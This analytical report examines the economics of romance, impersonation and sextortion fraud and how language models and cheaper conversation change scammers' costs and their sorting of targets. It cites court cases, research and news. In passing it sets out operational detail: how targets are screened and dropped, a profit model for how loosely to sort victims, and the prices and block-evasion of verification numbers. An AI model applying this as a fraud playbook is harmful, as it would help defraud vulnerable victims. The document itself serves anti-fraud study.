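# How Language Models Change the Economics of Impersonation and Sextortion Fraud

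## How romance fraud and sextortion work as a business

In romance fraud, an offender invents an identity, wins someone's affection online and uses it to get money. In impersonation fraud, the offender poses as a person or an office the victim already trusts. In financial sextortion, the offender demands money by threatening to release sexual images of the victim, real or fabricated. Lone swindlers have long committed versions of all three. Organized groups now run them over phones and the internet, with staff, training manuals and specialists who move the money.

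In the older of the two forms of romance fraud, the invented lover asks for help. *'I want to cry, I want to vomit'* (Linderman, 2026) describes the case of Jean Booth, a 43-year-old American who met "Donnie", supposedly a paratrooper serving overseas, on a dating site in January 2025. Donnie said he needed money for the nanny, then for school fees, house repairs, medicine and the paperwork to come home. Over 237 days and 10,449 messages, Booth sent more than $90,000 to someone she had never met or spoken to.

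The newer form is romance baiting, often called pig butchering. The offender builds the relationship over weeks in much the same way, then steers the victim into a fake investment. Unlike Booth, who knew she was giving money away, a victim of romance baiting thinks she is making money, and may put in savings she would never have given to someone asking for help.

### One romance-baiting case

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders of scam operations and five victims. It divides romance baiting into three stages, Hook, Line and Sinker, which can be called the contact stage (reaching targets), the trust stage (building the relationship) and the extraction stage (taking the money). *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer, 2026) found the same order in 26 leaked manuals that teach scam workers their job.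 The Chinese names for the stages translate as hunting, raising and killing. Both papers started from earlier research that already used three stages, so their agreement is not quite independent, but they rely on very different kinds of evidence.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint in Forfeiture* (2025) alleges that a woman it calls A.H. went through all three.

In November 2023, A.H., who lived in Mentor, Ohio, answered a text from an unknown number. Scammers do this contact stage in bulk. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a scam center in Myanmar, told the Associated Press that he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show that he had about 50,000 targets in one month, according to ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026).

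The trust stage followed. A.H. and her new friend, who she believed lived in Seattle, wrote to each other about hobbies and religion, and at some point the friend suggested cryptocurrency. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers in this stage send frequent personal messages, mirror the victim's interests and gradually mention their own financial success. This stage usually takes weeks or months, but Koorimannil's bosses gave him four days to make each victim fall in love, so the pace evidently varies a good deal between operations.

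Once the victim trusts the persona, the worker hands the conversation to a closer, a senior worker who gets the victim to pay. The victim may not notice the change because the name and photographs stay the same. The court papers don't show whether this happened to A.H.

On her friend's instructions, A.H. opened an account at Crypto.com, a legitimate exchange, and wired money to it. She bought cryptocurrency and sent it to an address the friend supplied, which she believed belonged to an investment platform. She put in $250,000 this way. The friend offered to lend her another $190,000. She declined, but the friend insisted, and the sum appeared in her balance. On screen, her investment appeared to have grown to more than $1 million.

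When she tried to withdraw some of the money, the platform demanded $174,406 to release it, and she paid. It then demanded $238,946 in handling fees, citing "suspicious activity", and she paid again. The last demand was for $300,000 to raise her "credit score" from 85% to 100%, at $20,000 a point. By then all her money was gone, including her retirement savings. When she said so and added that she could not repay the loan, the friend threatened to send people after her friends and family.

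She had lost $663,352, of which $250,000 was her investment and the other 62% was fees she paid to try to get her money back. The growing balance on the screen was meant to induce her to pay the fees as much as to invest.

Unlike in A.H.'s case, many operations let the victim withdraw real money early on. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2025) describes another victim, who invested $2,000, watched it "grow" to $21,000 and withdrew all of it. The payout cost the fraudsters perhaps $19,000, but it convinced the victim to invest more. The victim later saw a balance of about $2 million and paid $200,000 in supposed taxes to unlock it, and the fraudsters then asked for another $200,000 as a penalty. Victims who stopped sooner tended to do so when asked for taxes. A Michigan man refused to pay $4,060 after the platform's operators could not explain how a foreign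 company would pass his taxes to the US authorities, and he lost about $12,000.

### Sextortion and the impersonation frauds

Financial sextortion needs an image and a threat, and it can be over in hours or days. In a typical case, based on a pattern the criminologist David Maimon outlined in testimony, a man accepts a friend request from an attractive stranger, who flatters him and soon moves the chat to a private messaging app. The stranger asks him to perform a sexual act on camera as a sign of trust, and records it. The stranger then threatens to show the recording to his family and friends unless he pays. Paying does not destroy the recording, so the offender can demand more money.

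The contact stage of sextortion looks much like that of romance baiting. The trust stage is shorter, because the victim has to trust the stranger only long enough to undress. The offender then relies on a threat instead of the weeks of affection used on A.H. The two crimes also overlap. Maimon's *The Supply Chain and Modus Operandi of Online Romance Fraudsters* describes romance fraudsters who blackmail victims with intimate pictures the victims sent earlier, or who threaten to tell a spouse about an affair.

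Three impersonation frauds sit beside these:

- In a family-emergency fraud, the criminals claim that a relative is in danger, and Maimon has seen them send families fake kidnapping videos bearing a loved one's face.
- In celebrity impersonation, the offender borrows a famous person's name and face to court a fan or to advertise a fake investment.
- In official impersonation, the caller claims to speak for the police, a court, a bank or a tax office; a man who told another of Donnie's victims that there was a warrant for her arrest had her in a store buying $700 of gift cards before the cashier intervened.

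### Who runs them

Most large-scale romance baiting takes place in scam compounds, which are guarded sites, mostly in Southeast Asia, where many people, often trafficked, work. The UN human rights office estimates that around 300,000 people work in the industry across the region, and a single compound that Thai soldiers seized on the Cambodian border held 10,000, according to OPB's *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (2026). A compound charges several companies for space, food and protection, and each company has its own divisions. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. It had a personnel department, and 87% of its staff worked on contacting victims and building their trust. The manuals that Asyalı and colleagues read call workers "salespeople" and victims "clients".

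Sextortion and older-style romance fraud need no investment platform or months of payroll, so small crews can run them and commonly do. One man who wrote to Booth after Donnie faded away admitted he was a Nigerian posing as an Englishman because money was tight. He later asked her for money to stock a shoe stall, and she sent $400.

Small crews don't need a compound's departments because they can buy the same services. Maimon describes online markets that sell ready-made profiles, forged documents, scripts and training, and money movers who pass the proceeds between accounts. The kind of fraud doesn't always show whether a compound or a small crew is behind it. For example, US authorities seized a Telegram channel that recruited trafficking victims into a Cambodian compound to work on a police-impersonation scam, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes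 Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*.

Fraudsters can use newer software in any of these operations. Language models write, translate and polish messages, and can hold a text conversation unaided. Face swaps replace a caller's face with another on live or recorded video, and voice clones imitate a particular person's speech.

### The profit identity

A compound of thousands and a crew of three face the same arithmetic:

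> profit = people contacted × share who engage × share who pay × average payment × share kept after cash-out − (contact costs + conversation costs + extraction costs + overhead)

*People contacted* is the number of people who receive a first message, call or friend request. *Share who engage* is the fraction of them who answer and keep talking. *Share who pay* is the fraction of those engaged who send any money. Both shares are conversion rates, meaning the share of targets at one stage who move on to the next.

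*Average payment* is the average total a paying victim sends across all rounds. It varies widely between frauds and within them. One platform took $663,352 from A.H., while another in the same family of frauds took about $12,000 from the man in Michigan.

*Share kept after cash-out* is the share of the victim's payment that the group keeps after turning it into money it can safely spend. Launderers take a cut, banks reverse transfers and police seize funds. In the $2,000 investor's case, the U.S. Department of Justice traced one cryptocurrency address that took in about $8.66 million in under a year. The group had moved some $7.46 million of it onward before the company behind the currency froze the rest, so it lost about 14% at that point alone. The holders of the money in A.H.'s case lost more, as the government seized over $8.2 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ohio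 Woman Loses Life Savings in Cryptocurrency Investment Scam*.

Contact costs cover accounts, phone numbers and the labor of sending first messages. Conversation costs are mostly wages, or the food, guards and debt bondage that replace wages in a compound. Extraction costs include closers, the fake platform and the early withdrawals paid to victims. Overhead covers expenses that don't depend on the number of victims, such as rent, managers and bribes.

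As an invented example, suppose a group contacts 100,000 people in a month and 2% of them engage, which gives 2,000 conversations. If 1% of those people pay, the group has 20 victims. At $30,000 each, they pay $600,000, of which the group keeps 70%, or $420,000. If contact costs $10,000, conversation $200,000, extraction $50,000 and overhead $60,000, the group's profit is $100,000.

The marginal cost in this example, meaning the cost of handling one more target, is $100 per conversation. Of the 2,000 conversations, 1,980 are with false positives, targets who take up the group's effort but never pay, so nearly all the conversation budget is spent on them. Groups therefore try to drop poor prospects early. Maimon found that a fraudster who has failed with a target may still recover some money by selling the person's details to another fraudster.

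If the marginal cost of conversation halves, the group saves $100,000 and its profit doubles, but it defrauds the same 20 people. If instead the share of targets who pay doubles, there are 40 victims, extraction costs rise to $100,000 and profit reaches $470,000. Both changes could be reported as "more profitable fraud", but only the second adds victims. The group might, however, spend its savings from cheaper conversations on having more of them.

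The factors also affect one another. A group that contacts ten times as many people will probably reach less promising ones, so a smaller share will engage. Closers who demand more from each victim will scare some off before the first payment. Because the identity is true by definition, measuring how much a change in one factor affects another requires evidence about real operations.

### The binding constraint

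A bakery that can mix dough for 500 loaves an hour, bake 100 and wrap 300 can sell only 100 an hour. A second mixer would change nothing, because the oven is the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage limits total output. If the owner buys enough ovens to bake 400 loaves an hour, output rises only to 300, because wrapping is now the binding constraint.

A fraud operation is also a line of this sort. Its inputs include people to contact, accounts to contact them from, hours of conversation, closers, and the bank or cryptocurrency accounts that receive the money. If the invented group's closers can handle only 20 victims a month, software that doubles the number of conversations at no extra cost will bring them 40 people ready to pay, but they will still handle only 20. The group gains a little because the closers can now pick the wealthier half and raise the average payment.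 If the closers had been idle half the time, the same software would have doubled the number of victims.

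## What a romance-fraud operation spends and earns

The invented group in the last example made $100,000 a month from 2,000 conversations. Real operations don't publish their finances, so researchers estimate them from former workers' testimony, cryptocurrency records and victims' complaints. Most of these estimates cover 2021 to 2025, when people still handled most of the conversations, so they give a baseline for judging what automation could save.

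### The workforce

The most detailed staffing data come from the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped. They used insiders' accounts, floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched, and staff numbers that people in the personnel department confirmed. About 260 people (87%) contacted fraud victims and built their trust. That is between six and seven for each of the roughly 40 people (13%) who took victims through the extraction stage, managed the division, laundered the money or ran the technical systems.

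The 87% figure is a share of headcount in only one division. The share of costs that goes to conversation is almost certainly smaller, because a trafficked worker who gets a bunk, food and a fraction of the promised wage costs less than a software developer. Such workers are also easy to replace. One Malaysian survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers just had to copy and paste from scripts, though the company also trained them at length in giving a target "emotional value".

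In *A Wicked Problem* (2026), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) bases its estimate of 300,000 workers on a 2024 study by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) and on statements by UN experts and Interpol, not on a count. The UN experts and Interpol say only "hundreds of thousands". In July 2026 Amy Pope, head of the UN's International Organization for Migration, also put the number at about 300,000, according to the German broadcaster DW.

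Pope was describing people trapped in the compounds, while OHCHR's number covers the whole workforce, including managers and some people who knew what the job was. OHCHR believes recruiters deceived most of these workers about the work or the conditions, but governments rarely check. Of 6,364 people whom authorities removed from one special economic zone in Laos between September 2022 and December 2024, officials formally recognized 25 as trafficking victims.

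### Recruitment, debt and quotas

OHCHR surveyed 19 survivors about how they ended up in a compound. The sample is small, but the answers are consistent with other research. Someone they knew and trusted had recruited 37% of them, and another 37% had first heard of the job from such a person. More than half had a degree. They were offered ordinary jobs, such as restaurant work, sales or programming, and the promised salary persuaded most of them to go.

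Workers inside the compounds do some of the recruiting. One survivor heard that he could earn $300 to $500 for each new person, another remembered announcements offering up to $2,000, and a third learned that he could leave only if he found two people to take his place. If a company pays $2,000 for a worker and keeps him for 18 months, recruiting him costs about $111 a month.

Guards, locked gates and confiscated passports keep workers from leaving. ABC News' *Lured into an online scam network* (2026) describes an African man who spent almost a year in Cambodia trying to get home. Survivors told OHCHR of 16-to-19-hour working days and of morning assemblies where managers had low-performing teams tortured in front of everyone else.

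Most of the survivors received some pay, but none received all that the recruiters had promised. Managers deducted fines for small offenses and added missed quotas to a worker's "debt". One insider told Gressel and colleagues that his bill included a charge for "breathing seaside air". The company uses the debt to take back part of the wage and as a pretext for refusing to let the worker leave.

A company can make money from the workers themselves. One of OHCHR's interviewees paid more than $3,000 to settle a "bill" before his release, and managers asked another for $4,500. One victim faced a ransom demand of $30,000, and OHCHR has heard of demands as high as $100,000. Compounds also sell workers to each other. The profit identity does not include this income. The income gives a company a reason to keep workers who are bad at fraud.

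Quotas give a first idea of what managers expect each worker to bring in, though workers often miss them. A Bangladeshi man had to sign an 18-month contract that required him to make $200,000 in profit, or about $11,100 a month. A Thai worker described a target of $9,500 a day, about 26 times as much over a month, but that figure may have applied to a team or been a pretext for fines.

### A wage for comparison

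Compounds mostly don't pay a market wage, so it helps to look at people who do similar work for pay. In July 2026 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reported on a group of dating sites that charge users for each message. According to its investigation, chat operators in several countries pose as the attractive people in the profiles and keep customers writing. A man who said he had supervised a team of operators put his own pay at $400 a month. The operators worked on commission, but his pay suggests that they don't earn much.

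The company behind the sites, Social Discovery Group, disputes his account. It says he was an outside contractor who demanded inflated payments and threatened a disinformation campaign, and it denies employing chat operators, directly or indirectly.

Such pay is a small expense compared with what the sites charge. One credit costs 40 to 80 cents and buys a minute of basic chat, so an hour with one customer brings in $24 to $48. One customer's chatting covers the supervisor's monthly pay in 8 to 17 hours. One Australian user told ICIJ she had spent $136,000 in seven months, which she later recovered in a settlement. These sites earn more with every message, whereas a romance-baiting operation earns nothing until the victim makes a payment.

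Trafficked workers may cost even less than these operators. Insiders interviewed from late 2024 into 2025 told Gressel and colleagues that coerced labor was still cheaper than paying a developer for access to its language models.

### The price of everything else

An identity for setting up a dating or social-media profile costs $70 to $100, according to Gressel and colleagues. If a worker lost one account a week, replacing each one at $100 would cost about as much per month as the dating-site supervisor.

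The fake investment platform is cheap. A Chinese man held in a compound in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, heard from his team leader that a copied platform, with versions for computers, tablets and phones, cost a little over $200. This is one worker's second-hand account, but even at a hundred times that price, the money A.H. lost would have paid for the platform more than 30 times over.

Photographs of a real person also cost little. A Colombian model told ICIJ that a recruiter for dating sites paid her the equivalent of $83 for her first set of profile pictures, so generated faces can't save an operation much money on pictures.

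Researchers can directly observe one cost of extracting money from victims, the early withdrawals that operations allow. In *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, Griffin and Mei found about 98,700 payments a year between 2021 and 2023 that looked like these withdrawals. All were under $10,000, and they clustered at round amounts such as $100, $200 and $500. If they averaged $1,000, they would have cost the networks about $99 million a year, less than half a percent of the money that Griffin and Mei traced through the same networks.

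The costs of rent and protection are harder to estimate. Survivors told OHCHR that they saw police officers enter compounds and take payments from managers, but could not say how much the managers paid.

### How much the industry takes in

Griffin and Mei, finance researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, also produced the most detailed estimate of revenue. Cryptocurrency transfers appear on a public ledger, the blockchain, which shows every payment but not the names of the people involved. In the first version of their paper, which Fortune (2024) covered, they traced more than $75 billion over about four years. In a later version, they estimated the flow at $27.8 billion a year for 2021 to 2023.

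They started from 4,512 addresses on Ethereum, a major cryptocurrency network, that victims said scammers had directed their money to. They followed the money from each address through up to five further transfers, until it reached an account at an exchange, a business where people trade cryptocurrency and convert it to ordinary money. They kept the accounts that had received more than $100,000, because scammers are unlikely to send a victim that much, and added other accounts that seemed to belong to the same owners. Then they added up what all these accounts had received.

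The addresses victims reported had taken in $8.3 billion, while the final accounts in the traced transfers had taken in $94.6 billion. Most of the estimate therefore depends on whether the other $86 billion or so also came from fraud.

Taylor Monahan, who traces stolen funds for the cryptocurrency wallet company MetaMask, doubts Griffin and Mei's estimate. Protos' *Blockchain forensics expert has doubts over $75B 'pig butchering' report* describes her objections to the first version. She suspects that they counted some money twice as it circulated and mistook brokers and trading services for scammers. She thought the total was too high by "a few orders of magnitude".

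Griffin and Mei accept part of this criticism. Money that passes through two exchanges counts twice in their total, and the same accounts can hold the proceeds of other crimes. To avoid counting service providers, they stopped tracing at any address with more than 2,000 transactions, and halving that limit changed little. They also checked 27,868 addresses that people had reported for other kinds of crypto scam and found only 648 in their networks. But a broker who launders money for both scammers and illegal casinos would not necessarily appear in a scam report, so this check is inconclusive.

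Monahan's figure can't be right either, because an error of two orders of magnitude would leave $750 million, less than a tenth of what the reported Ethereum addresses alone received. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated $1 billion, but it seems to count mainly money sent to addresses already linked to scams, and it says the true total is probably higher. Both sides also have commercial interests, since Griffin owns the firm that supplied the tracing tools and Chainalysis sells monitoring services to exchanges.

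Readers can better judge the total's reliability by how much it changes with the assumptions. When Griffin and Mei counted only accounts that had received at least $250,000, the annual figure fell to about $17 billion. When they lowered the threshold to $50,000, it rose to about $33 billion. They think their estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, partly because it leaves out other networks that scammers use.

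Griffin and Mei's firmest estimate covers only five exchanges that Western customers use. They traced $5.6 billion a year leaving these exchanges, in more than 450,000 transactions averaging over $12,000. Little criminal money flows back into those exchanges, so little is counted twice, and they treat the sum as a minimum for Western victims.

Other totals are higher and vaguer. In *Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (2024), USIP estimates that these syndicates steal close to $64 billion a year worldwide. OHCHR calls the same $64 billion "profits" and UN News (2026) calls it revenue, a large difference for a business that pays for rent, launderers and protection. The Newlines Institute (2026), an American think tank, gives a range of $50 billion to $75 billion. The UN also has a figure of up to $37 billion for 2023. The headline of Heijmans (2024), *Southeast Asia scammers stole up to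 $37 billion in 2023, UN says*, presents it as the scammers' takings, but OHCHR describes it as the losses of people in East and Southeast Asia, which would exclude American and European victims.

### Revenue per worker

Dividing these totals by the number of workers gives a rough monthly figure for each.

| Source | Revenue | Workers | Per worker per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin and Mei, 2021–2023 | $16.9–33.8 billion a year | 220,000 | $6,400–12,800 |
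| USIP, Mekong region | $43.8 billion a year | 300,000 | $12,200 |
| Newlines Institute | $50–75 billion a year | 300,000 | $13,900–20,800 |
| OHCHR, one worker's contract | $200,000 in 18 months | 1 | $11,100 (a target) |

Griffin and Mei's central estimate of $27.8 billion gives about $10,500. The figure in the USIP row is probably too low, since some of the 300,000 work outside the Mekong region.

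The rows agree suspiciously well. USIP's $43.8 billion is exactly $400 per worker per day, counting every day of the year. VOA's *Southeast Asia scam centers swindle billions* reports another USIP estimate of $3.8 billion from at least 30,000 scammers in 2023, or almost exactly $350 a day each. These round numbers suggest that USIP may have multiplied a headcount by an assumed daily take. If so, dividing the total by the headcount only recovers the assumed figure.

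Neither Griffin and Mei's figures for money flows nor the Bangladeshi man's contract depends on a headcount. Both suggest roughly $10,000 a month, though the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

That is a modest sum for someone who may chat with 100 people in a shift. In a survey of 550 victims that Griffin and Mei cite, the median loss among Americans was $100,000. At that loss, a worker needs only one victim every ten months to bring in $10,000 a month. People who answer such a survey have probably lost more than most victims, and a worker whose victims lose less needs more of them. Even so, nearly all of a worker's conversations bring in no money.

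This figure also makes conversation costs look much smaller than they did for the invented group, where they took almost half of the money the group kept. If a worker brings in $10,000 a month and costs as much as the dating-site supervisor, that cost is 4% of revenue, or 12% if food, guards and recruiters tripled it. The company would gain at most that 12% by replacing the worker with free software, unless the software also found more victims or got more money out of each.

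### What victims report losing

IC3, the FBI's complaint center, recorded $8.6 billion in losses to investment fraud and $929 million to confidence and romance fraud in 2025. Romance baiting belongs in both categories, but a victim usually has to choose one. The Justice Department called A.H.'s case a cryptocurrency investment scam, although it started with a friendship. The romance figure therefore leaves out much of the money that criminals take through invented relationships, and the investment figure includes frauds in which no one pretended to be a friend.

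Weatherby, of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that IC3 received nearly 860,000 complaints in 2024, with total losses of $16.6 billion. Cryptocurrency investment schemes similar to those that compounds run accounted for $5.8 billion of these losses.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, collects its own complaints. ICIJ reports that the FTC received more than 70,000 reports of romance scams in 2025, with losses of $1.47 billion, or about $21,000 per report. Those losses are more than 50% higher than IC3's romance total for the same year. The totals differ because people choose where to complain and the agencies sort complaints differently. OHCHR notes that romance fraud cost victims in Britain an estimated £106 million in the 2024 financial year.

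Griffin and Mei cite a survey by a victims' group, the Global Anti-Scam Organization, in which most victims of romance baiting were between 30 and 60, many were well educated, and men and women were about equally common. The survey probably misses older people who never join an online group, but the age range makes sense for a fraud that depends on victims who have savings or can borrow.

Many victims never complain to anyone. All but one of the women who talked to ICIJ about the dating sites asked it to withhold their surnames to protect themselves, their families or their job prospects. Victims also have little to gain by reporting. In a study that OHCHR cites, only 22% of fraud victims in East and Southeast Asia got any money back.

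Analysts often scale up reported losses to account for unreported scams. Griffin and Mei cite a 2021 paper by K. B. Anderson, according to which only 3% of financial scams are reported. Multiplying the official figure by 33 would give the true losses only if people were as likely to report a small loss as a large one.

Suppose 100 people fall for a scam. Ninety-seven lose $500 each and don't report it, and three lose $100,000 each and report it to the FBI. Only 3% of the victims have reported, but their losses make up $300,000 of the $348,500 total, or 86%. Multiplying the $300,000 by 33 to adjust for the 3% reporting rate would give about $10 million, nearly 30 times the true loss.

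The same error would produce absurd results with real data. Americans reported losing $5.8 billion to cryptocurrency investment schemes in 2024. If that were 3% of the true amount, they would have lost over $190 billion, more than twice the highest estimate for the whole industry worldwide. The Newlines Institute estimates that Americans lost more than $10 billion to scams from Southeast Asia that year. If that is about right, victims reported somewhat more than half of the money they lost, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same frauds.

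## Finding and sorting targets

Most people who get a scammer's first message never answer, and most who answer never pay. An operation therefore has to reach many people cheaply and decide quickly which of them are worth a worker's time.

### First contact

The first message usually makes no request. It may just say "hello" from an unknown number, or ask whether the recipient is free at weekends or wants a part-time job, according to The Star's *Scam centres on the rise in South-East Asia despite crackdowns* (2025). Workers also approach people through fake profiles on dating sites and social media, often with stolen photographs. FRONTLINE's *Scammers Stole His Image To Lure the Lovesick* (2026) describes how scammers have used pictures of one man, Hunter, in hundreds of profiles over more than eight years.

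Some of the phone numbers come from data brokers, who collect personal details from breached databases, websites and mobile apps. Georgetown Law's *Text-Based Scams & AI* notes that this data can add a location and a demographic profile to each number. Di Girolamo (2026), who studied scam compounds' software for the nonprofit C4ADS, found in *Deceptive by Design* that scammers can also buy tools that screen numbers in bulk for use on messaging apps. Other scammers search for targets by hand. Ko Oo, who worked at a scam center in Yangon, had to find 28 potential targets a day, mainly Americans, according to the Myanmar news outlet The Irrawaddy.

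Koorimannil had 50,000 targets in a month, a volume some 60 times higher. He posed as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean, and worked across dozens of profiles at once. His targets lived in at least 17 countries, according to the June 2026 Associated Press (AP) story that ABC News carried. They included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a pastry chef in Turkey, soldiers in Iraq and a security guard in Poland.

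He can't have held conversations with all 50,000 people. At about 100 chats a shift, he would have reached some 3,000 people in 30 shifts, or 6% of the total, even if every chat was with someone new. Most of the others probably received an opening message and didn't reply. The AP's *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*, published in the San Mateo Daily Journal, does not explain how the targets were counted, so 50,000 is better read as the number of people contacted than the number of conversations.

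### Who gets dropped

Once someone answers, the worker starts collecting facts about them. A Malaysian survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to learn a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. Their team then decided whether to continue with the target.

Teams looked for people who had money and seemed lonely, responsive and not very skeptical. They dropped those who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. Workers encouraged promising targets to move to an encrypted app, supposedly for privacy, which also kept the dating site or social network from monitoring the conversation.

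### Herley's model

How strict this sorting has to be depends on what a wasted conversation costs. Herley (2012) worked out the relationship in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, starting from a puzzle about an older fraud. In that fraud, an email promises a share of a fortune to anyone who helps to move it, then asks for fees. On a website that catalogs these emails, 51% placed the money in Nigeria and another 34% elsewhere in West Africa. The senders named Nigeria even though "Nigerian scam" was already a stock phrase and they could easily have made up another location, such as Portugal.

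Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, noted that the email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a long, laborious correspondence. A believable email would attract many people who later get suspicious and never pay. An absurd one puts off nearly everyone except those most likely to pay, so the scammer filters out the others before doing any work on them.

The model describes a scammer who chooses whom to pursue out of a population of *N* people:

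> expected return = N[d·t·G − (1−d)·f·C]

Here *d* is the share of the population who are viable, meaning they would pay if pursued. The scammer can't see who is viable and has to rely on signs. *t* is the share of viable people who pass the sorting, and *f* is the share of non-viable people who pass it. *G* is the net gain from a victim, and *C* is the effort wasted on someone who never pays. The first product in the brackets is the gain from victims, and the second is the loss from false positives.

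The scammer makes money only if the income exceeds the cost:

> d·t·G > (1−d)·f·C

Dividing both sides by t, (1−d) and C gives the condition:

> f/t < [d/(1−d)]·(G/C)

The ratio f/t is the chance that a non-viable person passes the sorting divided by the chance that a viable person does. At 1, the sorting doesn't raise the share of viable people. At 0.01, a viable person is 100 times as likely to pass as a non-viable one.

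Suppose one person in 10,000 is viable and a victim brings in $2,000. Then d/(1−d) is almost exactly 0.0001. If a wasted conversation costs $20, one victim pays for 100 of them, so G/C is 100 and f/t must stay below about 0.01. If it costs $2, G/C is 1,000 and the limit rises to about 0.1.

At that limit the scammer only breaks even. Profit is highest when the scammer loosens the sorting until the next group of people let through would cost as much as it brings in. At $20 a conversation, that point comes when each additional victim arrives with about 100 additional non-payers. The number of victims found by then depends on how well visible signs separate viable people from non-viable ones. In one of Herley's examples, a scammer who compares a random viable person with a random non-viable one picks the viable one 90% of the time. That scammer earns the most by pursuing only 5.18% of viable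 people when conversations cost $20, and about 36% when they cost $2.

| Per million people | $20 per wasted conversation | $2 per wasted conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people | 100 | 100 |
| Expected victims | 5.2 | 35.8 |
| Non-payers pursued | 290 | 14,800 |
| Cost of non-payers | $5,800 | $29,500 |
| Profit | $4,600 | $42,100 |

When conversation becomes ten times cheaper, the number of victims rises nearly sevenfold, even though the population and the scammer's ability to judge people stay the same. The scammer spends more in total on failed conversations because there are about 50 times as many. The extra victims are people the scammer previously left alone because they were too hard to tell apart from everyone else.

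### What cheaper conversation changes

A scammer who can tolerate more false positives has less need for an absurd opening. A friendly wrong-number text puts off far fewer people than a story about stolen Nigerian millions, and leaves the sorting to the first few conversations. But language models don't fully explain the bland openings of romance baiting, because scam compounds already used them when people typed every message. Romance-baiting victims also pay far more than $2,000. If a victim brings in $100,000, even $20 conversations allow an f/t of 0.5, which requires very little sorting. Weeks of conversation cost more than $20, but at $200 the limit is still 0.05.

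Cheaper conversations also make poorer people worth pursuing. If a scammer's sorting has an f/t of 0.01, a victim must bring in $2,000 to cover the cost of conversations at $20 each, but only $200 at $2 each. Some of the people in Koorimannil's records, such as the security guard and an Indonesian student, may well have had little to lose. But the AP's list gives only their occupations, and Gressel and colleagues' insiders were still dropping people with little money.

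Translation lets scammers reach new populations. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that ChatGPT let workers write to people in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, and one of the products Di Girolamo examined covers more than 100 languages. Herley's formula leaves out the fixed cost of entering a market, but it is easy to add. If recruiting and training a speaker of some language costs $5,000, and the operation can reach a million people who speak it, the $4,600 in the table doesn't cover that cost. Translation software removes most of the $5,000, and cheaper conversation also raises the return. People who speak less common languages have probably been safer partly because few scammers could write to them, and they are losing that protection.

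### Where the model is too simple

Herley treats viability as something a person has or lacks before the scammer writes. flyingpenguin's blog post *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* argues that victims are not simply gullible. It says that scammers exploit particular biases, and that victims who are confident they can handle the situation ignore warnings from friends and banks. This objection applies more to romance baiting than to the emails Herley studied. Someone who would never answer an advertisement for a trading platform may invest after six weeks of daily messages from someone they consider a friend. The conversation makes some people viable, so *d* depends on its quality and length. Doubling *d* and halving *C* loosen the sorting by about the same amount, and a language model might do both.

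The blogger also calls Herley's premise a tautology. This is partly fair, because Herley defines viable people as those who pay, and any scammer would prefer them. The claim that absurd wording earns scammers more is not true by definition, but Herley inferred it from the wording itself, without records of what scammers earned from different emails. Senders who copied old letters could have produced the same 51%.

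The model also assumes that the scammer knows *d*, *G* and *C* and can afford to wait. Herley questions both assumptions. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $20, a scammer who starts with $10,000 has a 60.1% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At $2 an attempt, the same money pays for 5,000 attempts, and the chance falls below 1%. A compound that pools the work of hundreds of people was never at much risk of running out this way. It also sees enough victims to learn what they have in common, which is hard for a lone scammer when victims are rare. Cheaper conversation may therefore help small crews more than compounds.

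If many crews get it at once, however, they will write to the same people. Some of those people will already have lost their savings and others will have grown wary, so *d* will fall for every crew.

Finally, a false positive can expose the account a scammer uses to receive money. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models decoys, AI agents that pose as victims until the scammer reveals where to send the money. The decoy's operator can then report the account, which often belongs to a money mule. In the paper's simulations, fraud became unprofitable once decoys made up more than a certain share of scammers' targets. These are not field results, but they suggest that fraud can become unprofitable even when conversations are very cheap.

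*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) describes an experiment in which models played both sides of 1,200 short marketplace scams for $18.12, or about 1.5 cents a conversation. With the *d* and *G* used above, a scammer whose conversations cost less than about 20 cents could profitably talk to everyone without sorting. But suppose that one non-payer in 100 is a decoy and that each decoy costs the scammer a $500 mule account. That adds $5 to the average cost of a false positive, however little the conversation costs. The limit on f/t drops to about 0.04, so the scammer has to sort carefully again.

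### Numbers, accounts and platform tolerance

Herley assumes that the first message is free. That is nearly true of an email, which a language model can tailor to the recipient's social media posts for under a cent, according to *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026). But a text or chat request has to come from a phone number or account, and platforms close accounts that behave like a scammer's.

Opening an account is cheap. Most platforms text a code to new users to check that they have a phone, and sellers offer access to numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives prices from an index that researchers there built for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers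 must show photo ID. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in an interview that The Jerusalem Post published.

Verification codes cost little per account, but they don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Platforms now block many of the cheap virtual numbers that companies buy in bulk, while a number on a physical SIM card looks like any customer's. WhatsApp and Telegram codes cost more than most, averaging $1.02 and $0.89. Users there can see which country a number comes from, so a scammer who claims to live in Seattle would want an American one.

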